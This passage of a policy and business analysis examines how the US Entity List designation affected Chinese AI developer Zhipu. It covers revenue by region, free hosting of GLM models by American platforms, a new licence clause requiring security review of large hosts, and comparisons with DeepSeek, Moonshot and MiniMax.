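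Money can't help Zhipu if a supplier refuses to deal with it at all, but it can offset the milder harm that a designation can do, such as suppliers charging extra for the legal risk. Zhipu's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was very roughly 2.35 billion yuan. The company could easily afford a 20% surcharge on a bill of that size, which would come to about 470 million yuan every six months, less than 2% of what the July sale raised.

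## Foreign customers and American platforms

The designation does not forbid anyone to buy from Zhipu, but a foreign bank or ministry may avoid a company that the US government accuses of helping China's armed forces. Zhipu did not attribute any lost contract to the designation in its 2025 accounts. Its foreign sales were tiny before the designation and seem to have grown since. They are hard to measure, partly because many foreigners use GLM through American companies that do not have to pay Zhipu.

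### Revenue by region

The best regional figures cover the first half of 2025, just after the designation. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that 11.6% of Zhipu's revenue in that period came from overseas, including 11.1%, or 17.9 million yuan ($2.5 million), from Southeast Asia.

CGTN describes these percentages as shares of total revenue, which can't be right, because 17.9 million yuan is 9.4% of the 190.9 million total. The 17.9 million is 11.1% of Zhipu's on-premise revenue, which comes from installing models on customers' own machines. On that basis, overseas on-premise sales were about 18.8 million yuan in six months.

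Southeast Asia had previously accounted for only 0.5% of on-premise revenue. Even in 2024, Zhipu's best year before the designation, that would have been about 1.3 million yuan. Sales in the region therefore grew quickly from almost nothing, and the designation evidently didn't stop them.

Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that its 2025 revenue was "substantially derived" from customers in China and gave no regional breakdown. If a tenth had come from abroad, foreign revenue would have been about 72 million yuan, or $10 million. In the same accounts, it claimed customers in 218 countries and regions, but a single cheap subscription is enough to add a country to that count.

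### The Coding Plan

Zhipu's business with individual programmers has grown much faster than its government work. Three months after the designation, it released a set of open models on a new international platform, Z.ai. According to The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025), Zhipu claimed to charge 3% of the price of DeepSeek's reasoning model. It launched the GLM Coding Plan later in 2025.

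By December 2025 Zhipu was earning more than 100 million yuan ($14 million) in annual recurring revenue from developer tools and models, co-founder Zhang Peng said in Bloomberg Law's *Zhipu Grows Revenue and Users on Path to China's First AI IPO* (2025). Nine months later the company's figure was $1.6 billion, more than a hundred times as much, though the two numbers may not cover the same products.

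Use of the Coding Plan grew more than 23-fold between January and August 2026, even though Zhipu had raised prices and restricted sign-ups during the compute shortage. Over the same period, the number of users of Zhipu's online platform rose by 144% to 7.4 million, and the number of paying users active on a given day rose by 603%, according to the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. The growth can't be taken as a measure of foreign demand, because these figures are worldwide and Bloomberg Law treated the early revenue mainly as a sign that Chinese customers were willing to pay for AI.

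The August test of GLM-5.3-Flash is better evidence of demand outside China, because one of the two platforms, OpenRouter, is an American service that passes requests to many developers' models. The model reached the top of OpenRouter's rankings on its first day and set a daily record for tokens. Programmers liked it, but Zhipu had hidden its own name, so they didn't know that a company on the Entity List had made it.

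### Government projects and OpenAI's account of them

Zhipu also sells what it calls "sovereign AI". A government that buys it runs the model on machines in its own country, so it can keep official data there and does not depend on a foreign company to keep the service running. Open-weight models suit this arrangement well. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* reports that Zhipu has offices in Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and the Middle East, and joint "innovation centers" in Southeast Asia, including projects in Indonesia and Vietnam.

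The designation complicates such projects only a little. A foreign ministry can buy its own American servers and run GLM on them, subject to the rules that apply to its country. The designation would be an obstacle only if Zhipu bought the servers for the ministry.

OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that Zhipu was making notable progress in winning government contracts across several regions. In OpenAI's view, the aim was to establish Chinese systems and standards in emerging markets before American or European companies could. OpenAI's list of Zhipu's offices and projects closely matches eWeek's, so eWeek may not be an independent source.

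OpenAI had an interest in this. It was competing for many of the same customers, having launched OpenAI for Countries a month earlier to help foreign governments build data centres and adopt its models. Having a state-backed Chinese rival also strengthened its case for more help from Washington.

Zhipu's overseas on-premise sales in the same six months came to only about $2.6 million, which makes the threat look smaller than OpenAI suggested. But a contract can take a year or more to turn into revenue, and a ministry that builds its services around GLM may stay with it for a long time. OpenAI was mainly worried about this kind of dependence, which early sales figures don't measure well.

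Zhipu is also exploring deals in which a foreign computing company would supply the chips, Zhipu would supply the model, and the two would share the revenue. This would let Zhipu serve foreign customers without using its scarce machines in China. Depending on the contract's terms, such deals could also fall under BIS's November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

### How Americans use GLM without paying Zhipu

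Hugging Face, the American model-sharing site, distributes GLM's weights for free. It had recorded 442,064 downloads of *GLM-5.3* by 8 September 2026, two weeks after Zhipu published the weights. Users did not have to ask for permission to download them.

Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. GLM-5.3's count rose from 94,403 on 2 September to 410,074 four days later, which looks more like servers downloading copies automatically, or a delay in counting, than 300,000 new users. The count also excludes compressed copies that others have published separately, one of which already had more than 74,000 downloads.

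Hugging Face may also have actively promoted GLM. Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2* reports that Hugging Face offered six hours of free computing to people who wanted to try GLM-5.2, but the article is a repost and the claim is hard to confirm. If it is true, the designation did not make Hugging Face wary of being associated with Zhipu.

Most people don't have the machines to run a model this large, so they pay a host. Cloudflare, an American company that runs a worldwide network of data centres, sells access to several GLM models. Its developer pages mark GLM-5.3-Flash as "Cloudflare-hosted", and Cloudflare charges $0.15 per million tokens of input, $0.03 for input it has recently processed and $0.50 for output. The prices in Cloudflare's *glm-5.2* are $1.40, $0.26 and $4.40. Take an invented coding session with 100,000 tokens of new input, 800,000 of repeated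 input and 100,000 of output:

- GLM-5.2: (0.1 × $1.40) + (0.8 × $0.26) + (0.1 × $4.40) = $0.79.
- GLM-5.3-Flash: (0.1 × $0.15) + (0.8 × $0.03) + (0.1 × $0.50) = $0.09.

The customer pays all of this to Cloudflare. Both models have the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not require Cloudflare to pay Zhipu, and Cloudflare's pages do not mention a payment, though the two companies could have a private agreement.

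| How a customer uses GLM | Who receives the money | What reaches Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's API or Coding Plan | Zhipu | The payment, the prompts and any code in them |
| Cloudflare's service | Cloudflare | Nothing that the licence requires |
| Weights from Hugging Face, on the customer's machines | Nobody, for the model itself | Nothing |
| A revenue-sharing partner abroad | The partner and Zhipu | Part of the income, and whatever else the contract provides |

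American platforms can lawfully host Zhipu's models because they don't have to send Zhipu anything subject to export controls. However, an American customer who sends private code to Zhipu's own servers may be exporting that code.

Zhipu may lose training data as well as revenue when customers go elsewhere. The *Interim Results Announcement* describes collecting records of long tasks "through the developer ecosystem" and feeding them back into training, though the passage does not specify whose work these records contain. Zhipu could collect such records from sessions on its own service, but it does not automatically get them from sessions on Cloudflare's servers.

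### The move away from the MIT licence

Zhipu released its April 2025 models under the MIT licence and was still using it for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It wrote its own licence, called "glm-5.3", for GLM-5.3, but released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. Spheron, a GPU rental company, warned its customers about the new licence when the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

The new text follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition, according to an article by the Italian technology firm noze, *GLM-5.3*. A company must pass a security review by Zhipu before using the model commercially if both of these are true:

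- it sells "model as a service", meaning that it lets others run or fine-tune the model with real control over the inputs, parameters or training data;
- it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months.

The licence excludes products in which the model only powers particular features, and services that merely pass requests to another host. Some invented cases show how this works:

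| Business | Review needed? |
|---|---|
| Independent host with revenue of $2 billion | No |
| Host with revenue of $50 million, in a group with $12 billion | Yes |
| Software company with revenue of $50 billion that uses GLM-5.3 for a spreadsheet feature | No |
| The same company selling direct access to GLM-5.3 | Yes |

Cloudflare is well below the threshold and can host GLM-5.3 on the old terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are far above it, but so are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so the clause does not single out foreign companies. As noze points out, the model no longer meets the usual definition of open source, because companies above the threshold now need Zhipu's approval.

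Zhipu had a plausible safety reason to be careful with GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability had improved faster than expected. But the clause is an odd way to address that risk, because a small host needs no review, even if it is careless, and an attacker can download the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

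The commercial explanation seems stronger. The largest cloud companies can take the most business from Zhipu by hosting its models, and Zhipu alone decides what its review covers. That gives Zhipu something to bargain with, even though the licence requires no fee.

Unlike the MIT licence, the review creates an export-control problem for large American hosts. Zhipu might ask how a host's safeguards and access controls work, and sending it unpublished technical information about them could require an export licence. Answering a short questionnaire about company policy probably wouldn't require one, but undergoing a detailed inspection might. Zhipu's own terms could therefore keep GLM-5.3 off the biggest American clouds, even though the designation alone would not. Those companies can still host GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash without asking anyone's permission.

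### Refusals, bans and lost contracts

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve, such as China. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies had been able to buy through subsidiaries abroad. The new rule is the clearest refusal by an American AI company, but it applies to DeepSeek as well as Zhipu, so Zhipu's designation doesn't explain it.

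Zhipu used the new rule to seek customers, offering to help users of Anthropic's Claude models move to GLM-4.5 and giving newcomers free tokens. The move was fairly easy for programmers because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can run with other developers' models. Zhipu used it for several of its own tests of GLM-5.3. Bloomberg Law reported that use of Zhipu's subscription grew tenfold soon after its launch. Low prices may have contributed more to that growth than the rule did.

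US federal and state governments can also forbid their staff to use Chinese models. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. That June, members of Congress from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep models from China and other rival countries out of federal agencies. The act would cover GLM because it is Chinese, whether or not Zhipu was on the Entity List, but private companies could still use it.

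MLex had predicted in January 2025 that the designation would hurt business confidence in Zhipu as well as international cooperation. If it had frightened off important customers, on-premise revenue is where one would expect to see the damage, because those customers sign large contracts and have reputations to protect. The half-year figures, in millions of yuan, do not fit that story:

| Period | On-premise revenue | Online revenue |
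|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 161.8 | 29.1 |
| Second half of 2025 | 372.2 | 161.3 |
| First half of 2026 | 128.7 | 825.2 |

Zhipu's on-premise revenue roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025 and fell only in 2026, a year after the designation. Zhipu attributes the fall to being more selective about projects and to customers moving online. That explanation serves Zhipu's interests, but the timing makes the designation an unlikely cause. Most of these customers were in China, where an American blacklisting may do a supplier little harm.

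The accounts also show that one customer provided 59.5 million yuan, or 19% of revenue, in 2024, while no customer exceeded 10% in 2025. Zhipu may still have kept that customer, because total revenue more than doubled and the same spending would have made up only 8% of it in 2025.

Foreign companies have other reasons for caution. Zhipu reports that its security work with GLM had found 2,436 software flaws by the end of June 2026, and that it submits flaws to Chinese national databases. China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, oversees one of these databases. Zhipu presents the disclosures as grounds for trust, but a Western security team may well see them as a risk.

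A customer put off by any of this would probably choose another supplier, and the lost sale would not appear in anyone's accounts. The customer might even keep using GLM. An American bank that liked the model but did not want to deal with Zhipu could run it on Cloudflare, and Zhipu would lose only the revenue.

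## Zhipu compared with Chinese developers that were not designated

The best available way to judge how Zhipu would have grown without the designation is to compare it with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three similar Chinese developers that BIS did not designate. Zhipu has roughly kept up with them. It had the best model of the four in June 2026, though Moonshot was well ahead by late October.

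### Whether the three are still undesignated

A committee of US government departments approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026).

BIS then added no companies between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to the Bulgarian news report *Nvidia scandal widens* (Fakti.bg). When it resumed, it designated seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, none of which was DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

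MiniMax also told investors in its December 2025 draft prospectus, available on the Hong Kong exchange's disclosure website, HKEXnews, that it had not been subject to sanctions. The evidence for Moonshot is weaker. There is no sign that BIS designated it before October 2025, but neither BIS nor the company seems to have said whether it was designated.

### The four developers side by side

*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives scores for all four developers on the same index as of 17 June 2026. Artificial Analysis replaced that index with a harder version in late October (杨, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 2026), and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

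| | Zhipu | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the Entity List | Since January 2025 | No | No sign of it | No |
| Score in June 2026 (version 4.1) | 51 (GLM-5.2) | 44 (V4 Pro) | 43 (Kimi K2.6) | 44 (M3) |
| Score in October 2026 (version 5) | 32 (GLM-5.3) | 32 (V4.1 Flash) | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | — |
| Main models, June to November 2026 | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.4 | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | Kimi K2.6, K3, K3.1 Pro | M3 |
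| Capital raised | About 67 billion yuan since the designation | — | — | Up to HK$4.2 billion sought in its flotation |
| Known hardware | Over 100,000 Chinese chips for inference | Nvidia H800s for an earlier model | — | Rented, partly from Alibaba |
| Reported compute shortage | From February 2026, easing by August | — | — | — |

Dashes mark unconfirmed points. A dash in the last row does not mean that the company had enough chips.

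In June GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead of the next best model in the table. It also led on a newer version of GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, with 1,524 points against 1,418 for MiniMax's M3 and 1,328 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If the points work like chess ratings, GLM-5.2 would win about 65% of comparisons with M3 and 76% with V4 Pro.

Part of this lead came from using more compute per answer. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 tokens per task, compared with 35,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 24,000 for M3. Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.1, used 26,000, so the new model used about two thirds more. Zhipu released it during a compute shortage, and a company in desperate need of inference chips would probably have avoided such an increase.

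The October results are less favourable to Zhipu. Tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the new index, so developers gain less from training on published test questions. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher than GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek matched Zhipu's score with a "Flash" model, a name developers usually give their smaller and cheaper versions. GLM-5.3 was more than two months old by then, and Zhipu released GLM-5.4 a few weeks later, so timing may explain some of the gap.

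Zhipu came first in June, and in October it tied with one undesignated rival and lost clearly to another. Its release pace was about the same as Moonshot's. If the designation had badly held Zhipu back, one would expect it to trail all three developers on both dates. A moderate handicap would be hard to see in these results, because the differences between developers are much larger than it would explain.

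### MiniMax as the closest match

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, went public in the same week as Zhipu under the same exchange rules for specialist technology companies. It offered about 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). The company expected to raise about HK$3.8 billion after costs and spend around 90% of it on R&D (Liao, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, 2025).

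The monthly figures below are averages, and those for Zhipu assume 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | Planned for 9 January 2026 |
| Size of the basic offer | HK$4.3 billion | Up to HK$4.2 billion |
| Value at the offer price | About HK$51 billion | Up to HK$50.4 billion |
| Revenue per month in 2025 | $4.4 million (first half) | $5.9 million (first nine months) |
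| R&D expense per month in 2025 | $37 million (first half) | $20 million (first nine months) |

The offers valued Zhipu and MiniMax almost equally, although only Zhipu was on the Entity List. MiniMax had somewhat more revenue, while Zhipu spent nearly twice as much on R&D. The valuations show no visible discount for the designation, but these and other differences between the companies could easily obscure one of about 10%.

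The prospectuses are more useful on computing power. MiniMax's operating expenses rose from $14.4 million in 2022 to $290.4 million in 2024, which the company attributed mainly to cloud services for training. Its purchases from Alibaba Cloud, one of its suppliers, grew from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. The 2025 figure equals about a third of MiniMax's R&D expense for those nine months, although some of the capacity may have been used to serve its users.

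MiniMax, like Zhipu, relied heavily on rented computing power, even though it could lawfully have bought H20s without a licence in early 2025. This makes it more believable that Zhipu moved to bought services for commercial reasons. It also means that losing the right to buy servers directly hurt Zhipu less than it might seem, since a similar company that was not designated made limited use of that right.

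On US controls, MiniMax claims in its draft prospectus on HKEXnews that it developed its products without directly using any material American software or technology. It uses some American service providers for its business abroad, but says it could replace them with others of comparable quality and price. The claim covers only direct use, so MiniMax could still rely on American technology indirectly, for example through Nvidia servers in a Chinese cloud company's data centre.

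MiniMax warns investors that export controls could prevent its technology vendors in China from getting hardware, which could materially harm its operations. It also warns that the Treasury's investment rule could limit how much it can raise from American investors. Zhipu told its investors about the same kind of dependence on outside suppliers, but it also had to tell them that it was on the Entity List, which restricted its own purchases.

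MiniMax's R&D expense rose 30% year on year in the first nine months of 2025, while Zhipu's rose 45% over the full year. The periods differ, but these figures show no sign that the designation forced Zhipu to limit its R&D spending.

MiniMax is an imperfect comparison because it owes much of its reputation to consumer products, such as the video generator Hailuo and the chat app Talkie, while Zhipu sells mainly to companies and programmers. A designation might deter a bank that is choosing a supplier, but few consumers would check the Entity List before using an app.

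### What weakens the comparison

The comparison covers only four companies, so one good research team or one failed training run can matter more than the designation. It also leaves out Chinese developers that have fallen behind or given up. Zhipu, which looks ordinary beside three successful companies, might look lucky if the comparison included more developers.

BIS chose Zhipu deliberately, and the company's long-standing state ties may have attracted Washington's attention. The same ties may later have helped Zhipu find money, customers and computing power. If so, state support could have hidden real damage that the designation caused.

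DeepSeek is a better comparison in this respect. The US government committee approved adding both companies to the Entity List, and diplomacy seems to be the main reason only Zhipu is on it. But in 2025 a senior State Department official publicly accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and of trying to get advanced American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. After that, a cautious supplier might have avoided DeepSeek as well as Zhipu.

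Model scores are also a poor substitute for information about chips, which the developers mostly keep to themselves. A company with half as many chips as a rival can match its scores through better engineering or by learning from stronger models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of running a campaign to extract capabilities from its Claude models. If several Chinese developers train on the answers of the same American models, their scores will tend to converge even if their chip supplies differ greatly.

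Country-wide controls restrict all four companies, so comparing the companies can show, at best, what the designation added to those controls, but not how Zhipu would have fared without the controls or the designation.

### Why the effect depends on the country-wide controls

A designation puts a company at little disadvantage to its Chinese rivals while the US keeps the best chips from everyone in China. The disadvantage grows when the US relaxes the country-wide rules, because the rivals can then buy chips that the designated company can't.

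In this invented example, both developers can use the same Chinese chips and rent the same older Nvidia chips, but only the undesignated one can use new imports. The numbers are units of computing power.

| Source | Undesignated, strict rules | Designated, strict rules | Undesignated, looser rules | Designated, looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Older Nvidia chips | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
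| New imports | 10 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **90** | **170** | **90** |

The designated company has 90 units in both cases, but its disadvantage grows from 10% to 47%. If it could rent half of the 80 imported units, it would be 24% behind. On the usual reading of the rules, it was allowed to rent H20s, but the H200 policy prevents it from renting H200s.

By this reasoning, the designation should have mattered most in early 2025, when other Chinese companies could still buy H20s freely, and again from January 2026. It should have mattered least in between. The difference between Zhipu and companies that were not designated could widen in 2027 if BIS lets its suspended rule on subsidiaries take effect. Zhipu's subsidiaries would then need licences for ordinary American equipment that MiniMax's subsidiaries can buy without them.

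### What undesignated developers received in 2026

On this argument, Zhipu's disadvantage would grow in 2026 only if American chips reached its rivals. The best test would be a count of the H200s delivered to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but none of the three appears to have published one. Licence approvals would not prove delivery, because a Chinese company may have an American licence but lack its own government's permission to import the chips.

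Indirect evidence suggests that the benefit was limited, at least for most of the year. The White House's AI adviser said in January that China was rejecting the H200. In August, seven months into the new policy, start-ups were still having trouble getting imported chips. If the developers that were not designated had all received plenty of chips under the policy, Zhipu should have fallen behind all of them, but it was ahead in June and level with DeepSeek in October.

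Moonshot's results fit this account least well. Its score of 46 in October might mean that Moonshot had obtained many more chips than Zhipu, but it could equally come from a better design, a larger training run on hardware that Moonshot already had, or a newer model. Without information about Moonshot's hardware, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

The designation probably added little to Zhipu's difficulties up to the autumn of 2026, but it left the company exposed to a much greater disadvantage if H200s began to arrive in large numbers. This is a moderately confident guess, and delivery figures could overturn it.

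### Later designations

In March 2025, BIS also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute known for its open models, to the Entity List. The academy is a weak comparison for Zhipu because it does not depend on selling access to its models.

The seven entities designated in November 2026 supply computing power. They include Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS applies a presumption of denial to all seven, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia had put it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025.

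BIS cited a significant risk that the seven were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it described no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and promised to use every legal avenue, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba also develops models, but BIS designated only the subsidiary, so the parent can still buy whatever the country-wide rules allow.

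Unlike Zhipu's designation, designating cloud suppliers can restrict Chinese developers that are not on the Entity List themselves. A designated cloud company needs a licence for new American servers whoever its customers are, so DeepSeek or MiniMax could lose access to future chips if they rented capacity from one. Designating suppliers therefore narrows the difference between Zhipu and its rivals by making it harder for the rivals to use new chips.

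### Three possible aims of the designation

The US government may have wanted to deny Zhipu inputs, raise its costs or deter other companies from working with China's armed forces. BIS did not publicly say which of these aims it had, and the evidence on each is different.

The designation only partly denied Zhipu inputs, since the company could still rent computing power and use Chinese chips. Restrictions on named buyers can also be bypassed through companies that are not named. One of the sources in The Straits Times said the government had identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not designated them.

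The designation may have raised Zhipu's costs through legal checks, fewer suppliers and extra charges for risk, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. At Zhipu's own API prices, GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per task, the lowest of any model at its level on the June index, so any extra costs had not made it uncompetitive. But Zhipu was still losing money, so its investors, rather than its customers, may have paid some of those costs.

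The designation probably did worst at deterring other companies. To be deterred, they need to know what Zhipu did wrong and expect the same treatment if they do it. BIS's vague accusation gives them little idea of what to avoid. By June 2026 they could also read that the US government had approved DeepSeek for designation and then held back for the sake of relations with Beijing. A developer could reasonably conclude that its risk depended more on trade talks than on its own conduct.

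Still, a designation that the government has approved but not published can work as a threat, and DeepSeek may have become more careful once it knew about the designation. If the State Department official's accusation is right, DeepSeek was supporting the military at some point before or during 2025. Only support from January 2025 onward would clearly show that deterrence failed, and the accusation doesn't give dates.

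### What analysts make of such designations

Supporters of the Entity List mostly worry that the government uses it too little. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at CSIS, compared it to "whack-a-mole" because it only works if BIS keeps adding entities. He called the gap in additions after October 2025 the longest in more than a decade and thought it was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, saw the gap as a sign that trade policy was taking priority over an important national security tool.

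Their best evidence is the backlog of more than 100 companies, including Chinese suppliers of parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland. One person familiar with the matter added that designating obscure companies is especially useful because American exporters may not know what those companies do. This is a good argument for the list in general, but it applies less well to Zhipu, whose business any exporter could have looked up. None of these people offered a measurement of how much a designation slows an AI developer.

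Critics argue that controls push China to replace American technology sooner. The best known is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales to the controls. He has mainly criticised the country-wide ones. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the newest designations rest on presumed risks instead of proven violations, so companies can no longer tell which ordinary business is safe.

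Zhipu has adapted its models to chips from seven Chinese makers, which gives the self-reliance argument some support. But the country-wide controls give DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax much the same reason to use Chinese chips. Crediting the designation would require evidence that Zhipu moved to these chips earlier or further than the other three, and too little is known about their hardware to make that comparison.

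Zhipu's software work is probably a more lasting contribution than its chip orders, because other developers can follow the public instructions for running GLM on Huawei's servers and adapt them to their own models.
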